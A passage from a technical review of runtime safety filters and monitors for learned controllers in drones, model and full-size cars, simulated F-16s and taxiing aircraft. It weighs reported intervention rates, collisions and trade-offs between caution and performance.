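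The fallback caused many of the crashes in an early version of the filter. In a pilot test, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the filter was flying the drone, and most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera. The camera's field of view is only 73 degrees, so a drone that backs away from a visible tree may hit one it can't see. Hovering would avoid that collision but leave the drone stuck. The improved filter still has no formal guarantee, and Lee trained each version of the controller only once.

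Making a filter more cautious can increase the danger. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied learned controllers that keep small drones apart in traffic. Its filter has a setting that, when raised, gives more weight to how fast two drones approach each other. At the highest value, 20 seconds, near-collisions were almost as frequent as without the filter. The paper's explanation is that the controllers had learned avoidance manoeuvres that take several steps, and the filter, which uses only the current distance and closing speed, interrupted them with strong corrections.

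## What experiments on cars and ground robots found

A fallback is often easier to find for a ground vehicle, which can stop and wait, than for a quadrotor, which has to keep flying. But tracks are narrow, other vehicles come close, and stopping in the wrong place can cause a collision.

### A model car on wide and narrow tracks

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale model car with the sensors of a self-driving car. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues used it to test four learned controllers. These only steered, while a separate program held the speed constant. Two had learned to imitate a conventional controller that kept to the middle of the track, one from camera images and the other from nine laser distance readings. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for progress round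 the track. One was a neural network, and the other multiplied 271 distance readings by fixed weights.

Like ReachRTA, the monitor checks every position the car could reach. Twenty times a second, it computes boxes that cover everywhere the car could be within the next second under the current command, and it switches to the fallback if a box touches a wall or an obstacle. Large boxes can cause false alarms, so the monitor repeats the calculation with smaller ones while time allows. The fallback steers towards gaps between obstacles. The learned controller regains control once it has proposed safe commands for 25 cycles, or 1.25 seconds.

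Musau and colleagues ran 1,440 simulations of up to a minute each, some with six randomly placed traffic cones, and 80 tests on a real track without cones. The table shows utilisation, the share of time the learned controller was in command.

| Controller | Simulation with cones, 1.0 m/s | Simulation without cones, 0.5 m/s | Simulation without cones, 1.0 m/s | Simulation without cones, 1.5 m/s | Real track, 0.5 m/s | Real track, 1.0 m/s |
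|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, camera | 54% | 94% | 79% | 53% | 12% | 10% |
| Imitation, laser | 61% | 99% | 95% | 44% | 24% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning, network | 13% | 50% | 11% | 9% | 26% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, linear | 46% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 21% | 24% |

In simulation, every controller's utilisation fell as speed rose. The monitor always checks one second ahead, so the car needs three times as much clear track at 1.5 m/s as at 0.5 m/s. The controllers had also been trained for a speed of 1.0 m/s.

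The network trained by reinforcement learning took corners aggressively, and the monitor overrode it most of the time at 1.0 m/s even without cones. Adding cones made almost no difference, presumably because the walls were already triggering interventions. The linear controller was trained with the same reward but had over four times the utilisation, so the reward alone doesn't explain the network's low utilisation.

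#### Why the real car lost control more often

On the real track, no controller was in command for more than about a quarter of the time. At 1.0 m/s, the controllers' utilisation ranged from 11% to 95% in simulation but only from 10% to 24% on the real track. The laser imitation controller did best in simulation, while the linear one did best on the real track.

Musau and colleagues give two reasons. The controllers coped poorly with the change from simulation to reality, and most of the real track was less than 1 metre wide, while the simulated track was at least 2 metres wide. Suppose the car is a point in the middle of a straight track 1 metre wide, travelling at 1 m/s. If it holds a course more than 30 degrees off the track's direction, it hits the wall within a second. On a track 2 metres wide, it would hit the wall within a second only if it headed straight for it. A real car has width,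 so it triggers the alarm at smaller angles.

Bends make this worse because the monitor's prediction keeps the steering fixed for one second, so a car about to turn into a corner may appear to be heading for the outside wall. Predicting the steering instead would again require simulating the camera images.

The coarseness of the boxes was probably a minor cause. When the monitor's time limit rose from 10 to 25 milliseconds, average utilisation on the real track rose only from 15.5% to 17.7%. The monitor also regularly reached its smallest permitted time step without clearing the alarm.

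The return condition added to the loss because each false alarm kept the fallback in control for at least 1.25 seconds. If every intervention had lasted exactly that long, 10% utilisation would mean the learned controller drove for only about 0.14 seconds, or three cycles, at a time. A long minimum dwell time may also have slowed Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot.

#### Collisions despite the monitor

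The simulated car collided in 93 runs (about 6.5%), 53 of them at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation controllers. Musau and colleagues eliminated these collisions in later runs by looking further ahead, but they don't report how much this reduced utilisation. They had not verified the fallback, so the car could enter a state in which no controller could prevent a collision. They also chose one second based on how long the real car takes to stop, although the fallback steers round obstacles instead of stopping.

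The real car never collided in 80 runs, but with so few runs the true collision rate could still be up to about 4%. Musau and colleagues don't report lap times or runs with only one of the controllers, so we can't tell how much the low utilisation reduced performance.

### Blending two steering commands

Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, tried to avoid abrupt switches between two controllers by blending their commands. On their model car, DeepNNCar, a neural network steers using camera images and the current speed. A second controller detects the lane markings with conventional image processing and chooses full left, straight ahead or full right. The car's steering angle is a weighted average of the two commands, like the blend in Singletary and colleagues' drone filter, and W is the weight on the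 network's command.

In one version, W was always 0.80. In another, reinforcement learning set both W and the car's speed, with a reward for driving fast while keeping both lane markings in view. In this version, W was typically 0.95 on straights, 0.85 near bends and 0.80 in bends.

Over ten laps at 0.65 m/s, the car left the track in the bends 8 times with the network alone and 10 times with the lane detector alone. With the changing blend, it left the track 3 times. When the car set its own speed, it averaged about 0.4 m/s with the blend and between 0.29 and 0.39 m/s with the separate controllers.

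The evidence for fewer departures is weak. If two controllers were equally likely to leave the track and the departures were independent, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. The team also tested the blend on the same track used to learn its weights. If the blend could still choose its speed during these laps, slowing down for bends may explain part of the improvement.

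The blend can't rescue a network that misses a bend. When the network steers straight and the lane detector asks for the full 30 degrees to the right, the learned value of W is 0.95. The wheels then turn by only

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 degrees.

The system is therefore closer to averaging two imperfect controllers than to the usual form of runtime assurance. Ramakrishna and colleagues intend it for systems that can tolerate occasional violations, such as briefly leaving a test track. Their lane detector was unreliable above 0.35 m/s. Similarly, the autopilot that Luo and colleagues used as a fallback couldn't finish one of their tracks.

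#### The cost of running both controllers

Each control cycle took about 80 milliseconds with one controller and 130 with the changing blend. Ramakrishna and colleagues limit the car's speed so that it travels no more than 0.09 metres per cycle, because beyond that it may not have enough room to turn. The limit is

0.09 / 0.080 ≈ 1.13 m/s with one controller, and
0.09 / 0.130 ≈ 0.69 m/s with the blend.

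The lower speed limit mattered little on these tracks, since the car couldn't stay on them above 0.65 m/s. But the extra work also heated the onboard computer past 70 °C, where it begins to slow down. When the team moved some of the calculation to another computer over Wi-Fi, the car's speed fell from about 0.42 to 0.34 m/s. The average cycle became only 10 milliseconds longer, which would lower the limit to 0.64 m/s, so occasional long delays probably caused most of the slowdown.

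### Filters for race cars

In racing, a monitor has to act well before the car reaches the edge of the track, because a car that enters a bend too fast may be impossible to keep on the track. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) considers an oval with 20-metre straights and bends with a radius of 12 metres, where the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. If the tyres can accelerate the car at up to 9.8 m/s² in any direction, the fastest possible speed on the centre line of the bend is √(9.8 × 12) ≈ 10.8 m/s. With the same tyres, a car doing 20 m/s has to start braking about 14 metres before the bend, which is almost three-quarters of the length of the straight. The switching boundary therefore depends on speed, position and the shape of the road ahead. The paper's vehicle model has eight state variables, too many to compute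 the exact safe region, so the filter is learned from samples.

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a filter on a physical 1:28-scale car, on a track 0.80 metres wide. Eighty times a second, the filter plans 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. It aims to change the next command as little as possible, while also slightly penalising abrupt changes. The plan must keep the car on the track and end in a state from which a simple controller can hold the car near the centre line.

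The filter interferes less when that final set is larger. If every plan had to end exactly on the centre line at a fixed speed, the filter would forbid many fast lines near the edge, because the car couldn't get back to the centre within the plan's 0.75 seconds. Tearle and colleagues therefore compute an ellipsoid of acceptable final states around the centre line. A longer plan would also give the driver more freedom, but would take more computation.

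Unlike the F1/10 monitor, this filter can change the steering at every step of its plan, so it leaves a driver heading towards a bend in control as long as some later steering would take the car round it. This probably helps the filter avoid false alarms on a narrow track, although its car also had more room for its size than the F1/10. If both cars were scaled up to full size, its track would be about 22 metres wide, and a 1-metre track for the F1/10 would be 10 metres wide.

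In one test, a person drove the car with a joystick. The filter barely changed the commands while the driver steered normally. When the driver deliberately missed corners or swerved towards the wall, the filter corrected the steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In another test, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller that plans the fastest way round. As in Lee's tests, the network drove and then trained on corrections for the states it had reached, and the filter let it do this on a real car. In the first round, the network tried to cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly. By the fifth, the filter made almost no major corrections, and the car followed a path much closer to the expert's.

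Tearle and colleagues show the corrections as colours along the car's path but don't report an intervention rate or lap times. The tests show little interference with a competent driver, but without lap times we can't tell how much the filter slows the car. Timing the trained network with and without the filter would measure this, provided the network can stay on the track unaided.

The safety guarantee also has gaps. The planner treats the track edge and the final set as soft limits, which it can break for a large penalty so that it always finds a solution. The calculations for the final set assume constant track curvature. Tearle and colleagues found that the car handled changes between straights and bends in practice, but didn't prove that it always would.

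### When stopping isn't safe

Stopping was always safe for Phan and colleagues' rover, which drove among fixed obstacles. In traffic, stopping is safe only if the driver behind can also stop in time. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle and stops in 39 metres. A driver 30 metres behind at the same speed reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs about 90 metres to stop but has only 69, so the cars collide.

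If the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the driver behind stays at least 16 metres away. But the first car then needs 78 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over twice as far from the obstacle. An unnecessary emergency stop delays the car and is dangerous in traffic.

Assumptions about the car in front can affect the margin even more. In the next example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the protected car starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second after the car in front.

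| What the car in front might do | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brake at up to 6 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 25.5 m |
| Stop instantly, as in a crash | 64.6 m |

Cutting the protected car's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds would shorten the gap by 10 metres in each row, while changing the assumption about the other car alters it by up to 52 metres. A wide gap may not last in heavy traffic, because other drivers can move into it and trigger another intervention.

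Sometimes the safest response is to accelerate. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) simulates a car that has to merge between other vehicles and pull over. The car has two fallback layers based on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for how road users should behave and how much room they must leave. One layer tries to reach the stopping place safely, and the other only avoids collisions.

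In one run, the first layer accelerated to merge in front of another car. The collision-avoiding layer took over when a third car braked, then returned control once the braking ended. In another run, the third car braked for longer, and merging in front became unsafe. The first layer then braked and merged behind instead. With only a stopping fallback, the car might have stayed in a traffic lane instead of reaching the roadside.

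Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, also use a fallback that takes moving traffic into account. Their system, Simplex-Drive, switches between a controller trained by reinforcement learning and a fallback based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if another vehicle kept its current velocity. Chen and colleagues prove the design correct and report that it stayed safe without losing performance in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, even when the learned controller drifted towards danger.

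### Failing the mission without a collision

Good performance in a lane change doesn't guarantee that the car completes its journey. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this in a highway simulator in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. The car had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within a limited budget. They introduced faults that made the high-level planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste the budget. The fallback followed the lane and slowed down.

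Their own monitor predicts the effect of each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision or the edge of the road, or if it could no longer complete the mission. They compared it with five other configurations, including an adapted version of Simplex-Drive and ORCA, a collision-avoidance method. They ran each configuration 108 times with faults.

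| Configuration | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted area | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty planner alone | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks only the current mission state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety only | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex-Drive, adapted | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

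The published 95% confidence intervals for the completion rates extend about 8 or 9 percentage points either way, so the first five results are hard to tell apart. The intervals may also be too narrow, because all the runs used only three random seeds, but the increase to 73% is still large.

The second row shows that frequent interventions don't help if they come too late. The monitor activated the fallback about 30 times per run, but the car completed no more missions than it did without the monitor, because slowing down can't undo a missed checkpoint. ORCA activated its fallback even more often, and the car entered restricted areas in 41% of runs. That increase could be due to chance, but a controller that only avoids traffic may well steer into a restricted area to do so.

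A safe fallback can also make a mission impossible by using up time. Suppose a car has 1,000 metres left and 50 seconds to cover them, so it needs to average 20 m/s. If the fallback drives at 10 m/s for 10 seconds, the car has 900 metres and 40 seconds left and must average 22.5 m/s. If the speed limit is 22 m/s, the car can no longer arrive on time, although it was never in danger. A monitor could avoid this by checking how both the proposed command and the fallback would affect the mission, but Tsai and Hariri's algorithm checks only the proposed command.

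Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions under their monitor. The fallback had acted in all of them but couldn't save the mission, and 21 involved dense traffic. They conclude that the main problem was weak recovery rather than late detection. Of the 30 missions, 24 also involved a driving-safety failure, so the fallback needed to be better at avoiding danger as well as at completing the mission.

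#### Looking further ahead

Tsai and Hariri also varied how many steps their monitor looks ahead. In separate runs without faults, they measured the false rejection rate, the share of workable commands that the monitor rejected.

| Steps ahead | Missions completed, with faults | Fallback activations per run, with faults | False rejections, without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
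| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

Looking further ahead reduced the number of interventions, probably because rejecting one command early can prevent a long series of late interventions. It increased false rejections at first, but they then fell from 11% to 2% at eight steps, which is hard to explain and may be due to the small number of runs. The average numbers of activations and completed missions without faults are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting.

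Without faults, the car completed between 67% and 100% of its missions, depending on the setting. Tsai and Hariri don't give the completion rate without the monitor, so we can't tell whether the false rejections caused any of the failures.

The planner in these experiments followed fixed rules. In a smaller test with 36 runs per configuration, Tsai and Hariri replaced it with a neural network trained for highway driving but not for these missions. The network completed 28% of the missions on its own, 25% with a monitor that checked only driving safety and 75% with the mission-level monitor. The rule-based planner also completed 75% with the mission-level monitor. The equal results suggest that the monitor and fallback largely determined the outcome, although with so few runs the match could be a coincidence.

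## What experiments on aircraft models found

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it can't stop when in difficulty, as a car usually can. Its fallback must be a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as circling, until a person or another controller takes over. Circling takes a lot of room. At speed v and turning rate ω, the circle has a radius of v/ω. The F-16s that Mehmood and colleagues simulated flew at 246 m/s, so a turn of 3 degrees per second has a radius of about 4.7 kilometres.

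A sharper manoeuvre needs less room, as long as it ends in flight that the aircraft can sustain. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive at constant speed loses a height of about

(v²/g) × ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1)),

where θ is the angle of the dive, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and n is the lift during the pull-up as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. For a 30-degree dive at 246 m/s, this is about 200 metres at 5 g and 400 metres at 3 g. Each second of delay before the pull-up adds another 123 metres.

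Designers can't simply add a wide margin when people are on board. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists requirements for a neural network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The monitor may act only when necessary, and its manoeuvres must stay within the limits of the aircraft's structure and, in flight tests, of the pilot's body. The paper also recommends setting acceptable rates of false alarms and missed dangers during design.

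These requirements conflict, because a gentler manoeuvre has to start earlier. Suppose a pilot routinely dives at 30 degrees and pulls out 450 metres above the ground. If the aircraft takes a second to respond, a monitor that pulls up at 5 g can wait until about 326 metres, so it never interferes. A monitor limited to 3 g has to act at about 523 metres, so it interrupts every dive. Pilots may then switch the system off, as one F-16 pilot warned.

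### Letting F-16s pass closer together

Mehmood and colleagues tested their black-box design on F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and headed for the opposite side, so that they would all meet in the middle. The main controller only flew straight, and the neural networks were in the fallback planner. These networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and advise an aircraft to carry on or to make a weak or strong turn to one side. ACAS Xu was originally designed for encounters between two aircraft, so the team ran it for every pair.

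Every two seconds, the planner simulates one more cycle of straight flight followed by the turns that the networks would advise. The monitor accepts the plan if all aircraft stay at least 1,500 feet apart and within the limits of the flight model. By the end of the plan, all of them must be nearly level, with the distance between every pair growing for several seconds. If two aircraft then fly straight, with relative position p and relative velocity w, their squared distance after time t is

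|p|² + 2(p·w)t + |w|²t².

Once this expression starts to grow, it never shrinks again, so the aircraft can't collide later.

The table compares this system with aircraft that follow the networks' advice directly.

| Aircraft | Diameter of starting circle | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
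| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks kept the aircraft more than three times the required 1,500 feet apart, and the monitor allowed much smaller detours. With three, the same networks let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. A system can therefore be too cautious in one situation and unsafe in another, and a uniformly wider margin would fix only the second problem. Part of the difference with four aircraft may arise because the networks were not designed for a 1,500-foot separation. Mehmood and colleagues show the flight paths but do not report their lengths or the flying times, so they do not quantify the saving.

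The 15 aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed one. They came within half a foot of the 1,500-foot limit, which was possible only because the simulation used exact positions and an exact model. Two F-16s flying head-on at this speed close half a foot in about 0.3 milliseconds. In real use, engineers would have to add the position error to the limit, so the aircraft would make wider detours.

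Until the monitor accepts a plan, the stored plan is for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever. With 15 aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second, neighbouring circles overlap. The aircraft would still stay about 13,000 feet apart, but only because they all turn in step, so the safety of this fallback depends on timing as well as space.

Computing time could also cause interventions. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. In a two-second cycle, one processor could therefore simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds each for 15 aircraft. A straight flight across the large circle takes about 112 seconds. Without faster code or several processors, the monitor in a real system would often run out of time and keep the stored plan.

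Mehmood and colleagues also tested the design on ground robots with a planner they had deliberately weakened by cutting its calculations short. With seven robots, the planner proposed paths that crossed, and the monitor carried out the stored plan instead. The 12-robot test with ten rejected plans was a similar stress test. Each scenario was run once, from symmetrical starting positions that force an encounter in the middle. These runs show that the monitor can handle difficult cases with an unreliable fallback planner, but they don't establish an intervention rate, and interventions could be far less frequent in ordinary traffic than in these tests.

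### Learning when to switch

A monitor that makes a forecast in every cycle does most of its computation during flight. Miller and colleagues moved that computation into training. Their monitor is a neural network trained on simulated flights to choose the better of two controllers for the current state. Both controllers are conventional, so the monitor is the only learned part.

The training goal is to keep the untrusted controller in command as much as possible without ever entering an unsafe state. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single score and can't enforce a separate safety rule. Miller and colleagues therefore put the rule into the score. Each step under the untrusted controller earns 1 point, and an unsafe state costs

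r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)) points,

where r is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less, and n is the number of states in the model.

The penalty is large enough that, even after discounting, it outweighs the most reward a run can earn, r/(1 − γ). A switching rule that depends only on the current state must repeat itself within n steps, so if it ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so before step n, when more than γⁿ of the penalty remains. Every unsafe rule therefore has a negative total, while a safe rule has a total of at least zero. If a safe rule exists, the highest-scoring rule is the best of the safe ones.

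#### Where the learned switch won and lost

The scenarios resemble those of the RTAEval tool, in which a follower must hold its place behind a leader. Miller and colleagues compared their switch with the two monitors tested with that tool: SimRTA, which simulates the path ahead, and ReachRTA, which covers all possible paths.

The table gives average utilisation over three starting conditions and the shortest time to collision in any of them. The four-follower scenario had one starting condition and no SimRTA result.

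| Scenario | Utilisation, SimRTA | Utilisation, ReachRTA | Utilisation, learned | Time to collision, SimRTA | Time to collision, ReachRTA | Time to collision, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 68% | 15% | 64% | Violation | Violation | 617 ms |
| Aircraft in two dimensions | 67% | 26% | 50% | 111 ms | 153 ms | 86 ms |
| The same with an obstacle | 52% | 77% | 52% | 34 ms | 32 ms | 179 ms |
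| Aircraft in three dimensions | 66% | 65% | 88% | 373 ms | 482 ms | 639 ms |
| Four followers | – | 54% | 47% | – | 1 ms | 212 ms |

In three dimensions, the learned switch had the highest utilisation and left the most time to collision. In two dimensions without an obstacle, SimRTA beat it on both measures. ReachRTA had higher utilisation than the learned switch with an obstacle and with four followers, partly because it let the aircraft come much closer to a collision.

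ReachRTA sometimes had higher utilisation than SimRTA, even though it considers more possible paths and should intervene at least as readily from any given state. This can happen because the first intervention changes the rest of the flight, and an early one can put the follower in a position where it needs fewer later.

The two conventional monitors were also weaker than they could have been. Outside the cruise control scenario, both switched at the edge of the unsafe states instead of the edge of the recoverable region, which is one of the two lookahead errors that can make a monitor unsafe. The results therefore don't show whether a learned switch would outperform a monitor with an accurate recoverable region. In cruise control, the team used the recoverable region, which should have prevented collisions, yet SimRTA failed from two starting conditions and ReachRTA from one. Miller and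 colleagues don't explain these failures, but one possible cause is that the runs started outside the region.

The learned switch took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision in every scenario, while SimRTA took more than 360 milliseconds with one aircraft in three dimensions.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof requires finitely many states, a fixed starting state and a training process that finds the best possible switching rule. The experiments meet none of these conditions exactly. The simulated aircraft move through a continuous space, and two of the three starting conditions in each single-follower scenario differed from those in training.

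The penalty was also smaller than the proof requires. With γ = 0.995, the value used in the experiments, a model with a million states would need a penalty more than 2,000 digits long. Miller and colleagues instead set n to the number of steps in a run. For a run of 400 steps, this gives a penalty of about 1,485 points, but the proof then doesn't cover later steps. Random wind would require an even larger penalty, because the formula then also divides by the probability of the least likely path.

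Training didn't find the best safe rule, at least for the runs with the obstacle. In 100 randomised runs, ReachRTA reached 78% utilisation without a violation, while the learned switch reached 53%. The evidence that the learned switch is safe is that the team discarded networks that failed in simulation and saw no violations in 100 randomised runs of each scenario. By the rule of three, the true failure rate in each scenario could still be up to about 3%.

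#### More utilisation but not always a better flight

Miller and colleagues also trained switches with a reward for time spent in the right area behind the leader. In cruise control, this switch used the untrusted controller only 6% of the time, compared with 65% for the switch that maximised utilisation. The fallback was evidently better at holding position, so maximising utilisation would have been the wrong goal.

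In three dimensions, utilisation was 60% with the position reward and 89% with the utilisation reward, but the average distance from the leader was almost the same. In two dimensions, ReachRTA had the lowest utilisation (7%) and the smallest average distance (99 units, compared with 177 for the switch trained for utilisation). Distance is only a rough guide to success, because the follower is supposed to be some way behind the leader. Miller and colleagues don't report how long each follower spent there, so we can't tell from their tables which monitor did the task best.

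They also show that some missions have no best switching rule. Suppose an aircraft must eventually visit a checkpoint but earns points only elsewhere. It can always earn slightly more by making one more trip before the visit, so for every plan there is a better one. A rule that depends only on the current state does even worse in their example, because it either never reaches the checkpoint or earns nothing. A deadline would solve this by limiting how often the aircraft can postpone the visit.

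### When the recovery ends the flight

A needless intervention hurts performance most when the fallback can't hand back control. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) studied a six-rotor drone whose only recovery is to switch off its motors and open a parachute. The drone has to follow a planned route inside a box of permitted airspace. They simulated it with the Small Unmanned Aircraft Trajectory Modeler, a MATLAB toolset that tracks more than 250 variables. Winds chosen at random for each flight pushed the unprotected drone out of the box about a quarter of the time.

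The baseline rule opens the parachute when the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge. Like the rover's braking rule, it ignores the direction of travel, and it may act too late if the drone is flying quickly toward the edge.

The learned rule also uses the drone's speed and the wind. It calculates one weighted sum for continuing and one for opening the parachute, then selects the action with the higher sum. Lazarus and colleagues preferred this to a neural network because a weighted sum is easier to verify.

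In training, leaving the box costs 1 point and opening the parachute costs α. Suppose the monitor has to decide now, and the parachute would certainly keep the drone inside. If the drone would otherwise leave with probability p, opening the parachute is worthwhile when

p > α.

With α = 0.1, a monitor right at this threshold ends nine good flights for every excursion it prevents. A smaller α makes the monitor more cautious. By choosing α, the operator therefore decides how many lost missions to accept to avoid one excursion.

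A recovery that can't be undone also makes training harder, because the first parachute opened during random exploration ends the flight. If the algorithm picks at random in 1% of steps, and half of those picks open the parachute, about 99% of 1,000-step flights end that way. The algorithm then has almost no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this problem by first training the algorithm on flights under the baseline rule.

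They varied the distance in the baseline rule and α in the learned one, and plotted how often each version opened the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside the box. The learned rule gave the better trade-off throughout. For comparison, if the parachute always worked, opening it at the start of a randomly chosen 40% of flights would raise the share that stayed inside from 75% to 85%. A perfect monitor would open it only in the 25% of flights that needed it and keep every drone inside. A monitor that kept every drone inside but opened the parachute in 40% of flights would end 15% of all flights unnecessarily.

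The result may not carry over to other routes, because all the tests used one simple mission with four waypoints. The rule also relies on a weighted sum of speeds, which can't treat two opposite walls alike. If flying right raises the score for opening the parachute, then flying left lowers it, even when the drone is about to cross the left-hand wall. Replacing these speeds with the speed towards the nearest wall would fix this and keep the rule just as easy to verify. The parachute model added drag only vertically, so the simulation may have underestimated how far the wind would carry a falling drone.

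### Taxiing with a camera

An aircraft on the ground can stop, but a needless stop leaves it standing on the runway, so Cofer (2020) made avoiding such stops an explicit goal in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. In his demonstration, a neural network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images and guides the steering. Separate monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relies on whichever of these estimates is most certain.

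The system can command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. It also shortens the stopping distance, so the halt command can come later. With braking of 1 m/s², an aircraft needs 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s but only 12.5 metres from 5 m/s. The slow command must come early, however, because an aircraft that starts braking from 10 m/s with only 50 metres left must keep braking until it stops.

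Cofer tested the design with deliberately poor networks, such as one trained only on morning images and used in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but he does not report how many needless stops the slow command prevented. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) also uses taxiing to demonstrate how such an architecture can keep an aircraft safe.

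He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, reduce false alarms by ignoring brief faults. One of their rules, for example, raises an alarm only if the aircraft is near the right-hand edge and keeps pointing right for more than 10 seconds. An aircraft travelling at 5 m/s and 5 degrees off course moves 4.4 metres sideways in that time, so the 10-second count has to start at least that far from the edge.

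The design also has a second neural network, which the monitor tries before it resorts to the fallback. The second network performs worse overall, but dirt on the camera lens affects it less. If dirt appears where it would cause errors in the first network, the monitor switches to the second and the aircraft keeps taxiing. A separate rule limits how often control may switch back and forth.

The largest restriction in He and Schumann's design is on operating hours, which a log of interventions wouldn't show. The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., less than a quarter of the day, because the network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m. and the aircraft's own shadow causes errors in the afternoon. Training on afternoon images might recover many of the lost hours, but tuning the monitor couldn't.

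#### Alarms that matter to the aircraft

A camera-based controller can make a large error without endangering the aircraft. If the aircraft is in the middle of the runway and corrects its course a few seconds later, an alarm would only delay it. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) therefore trained a monitor to recognise images that eventually lead the aircraft off the runway, whatever the size of the network's error at that moment.

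Chakraborty and colleagues studied a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies. From samples of the controller's behaviour, they estimated the set of states from which the aircraft would leave the runway in each condition. They then trained a monitor using images from those states as examples of failure. They reported that it identified failures of the whole system better than monitors based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty. They also calibrated the monitor to catch a chosen share of failures. Catching a higher share makes the system safer but would usually cause more false alarms.

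*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), an earlier version of this work, describes a mild fallback that slows the aircraft when the monitor raises an alarm. The aircraft drifts sideways at a rate of v sin θ, where v is its speed and θ is its heading error, so halving the speed halves the drift while it turns back, provided it can still turn at the same rate. The normal controller resumes control at the first image that raises no alarm. This fallback made the set of dangerous starting states appreciably smaller. The paper also found that one alternative monitor was too conservative and held the aircraft back. Counting only avoided failures would miss the time lost this way.

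Designers can also choose when errors in the camera's estimates reduce performance. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* illustrates the danger of these errors with 20 simulated runs of a network trained in clear morning weather. Rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway in every run. The paper's method sets a limit on the error the normal controller must tolerate and triggers the fallback when the error appears to exceed it.

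With a generous error limit, the fallback takes control less often, but the aircraft has to keep further from the edge even in good weather. If the edge is 10 metres from the centreline, tolerating an error of 1 metre leaves 9 metres on each side for the estimated position, while tolerating 3 metres leaves only 7. The paper reports a low rate of false alarms in simulated taxiing, and notes that the performance loss depends on how well the alarm signal tracks the real error.
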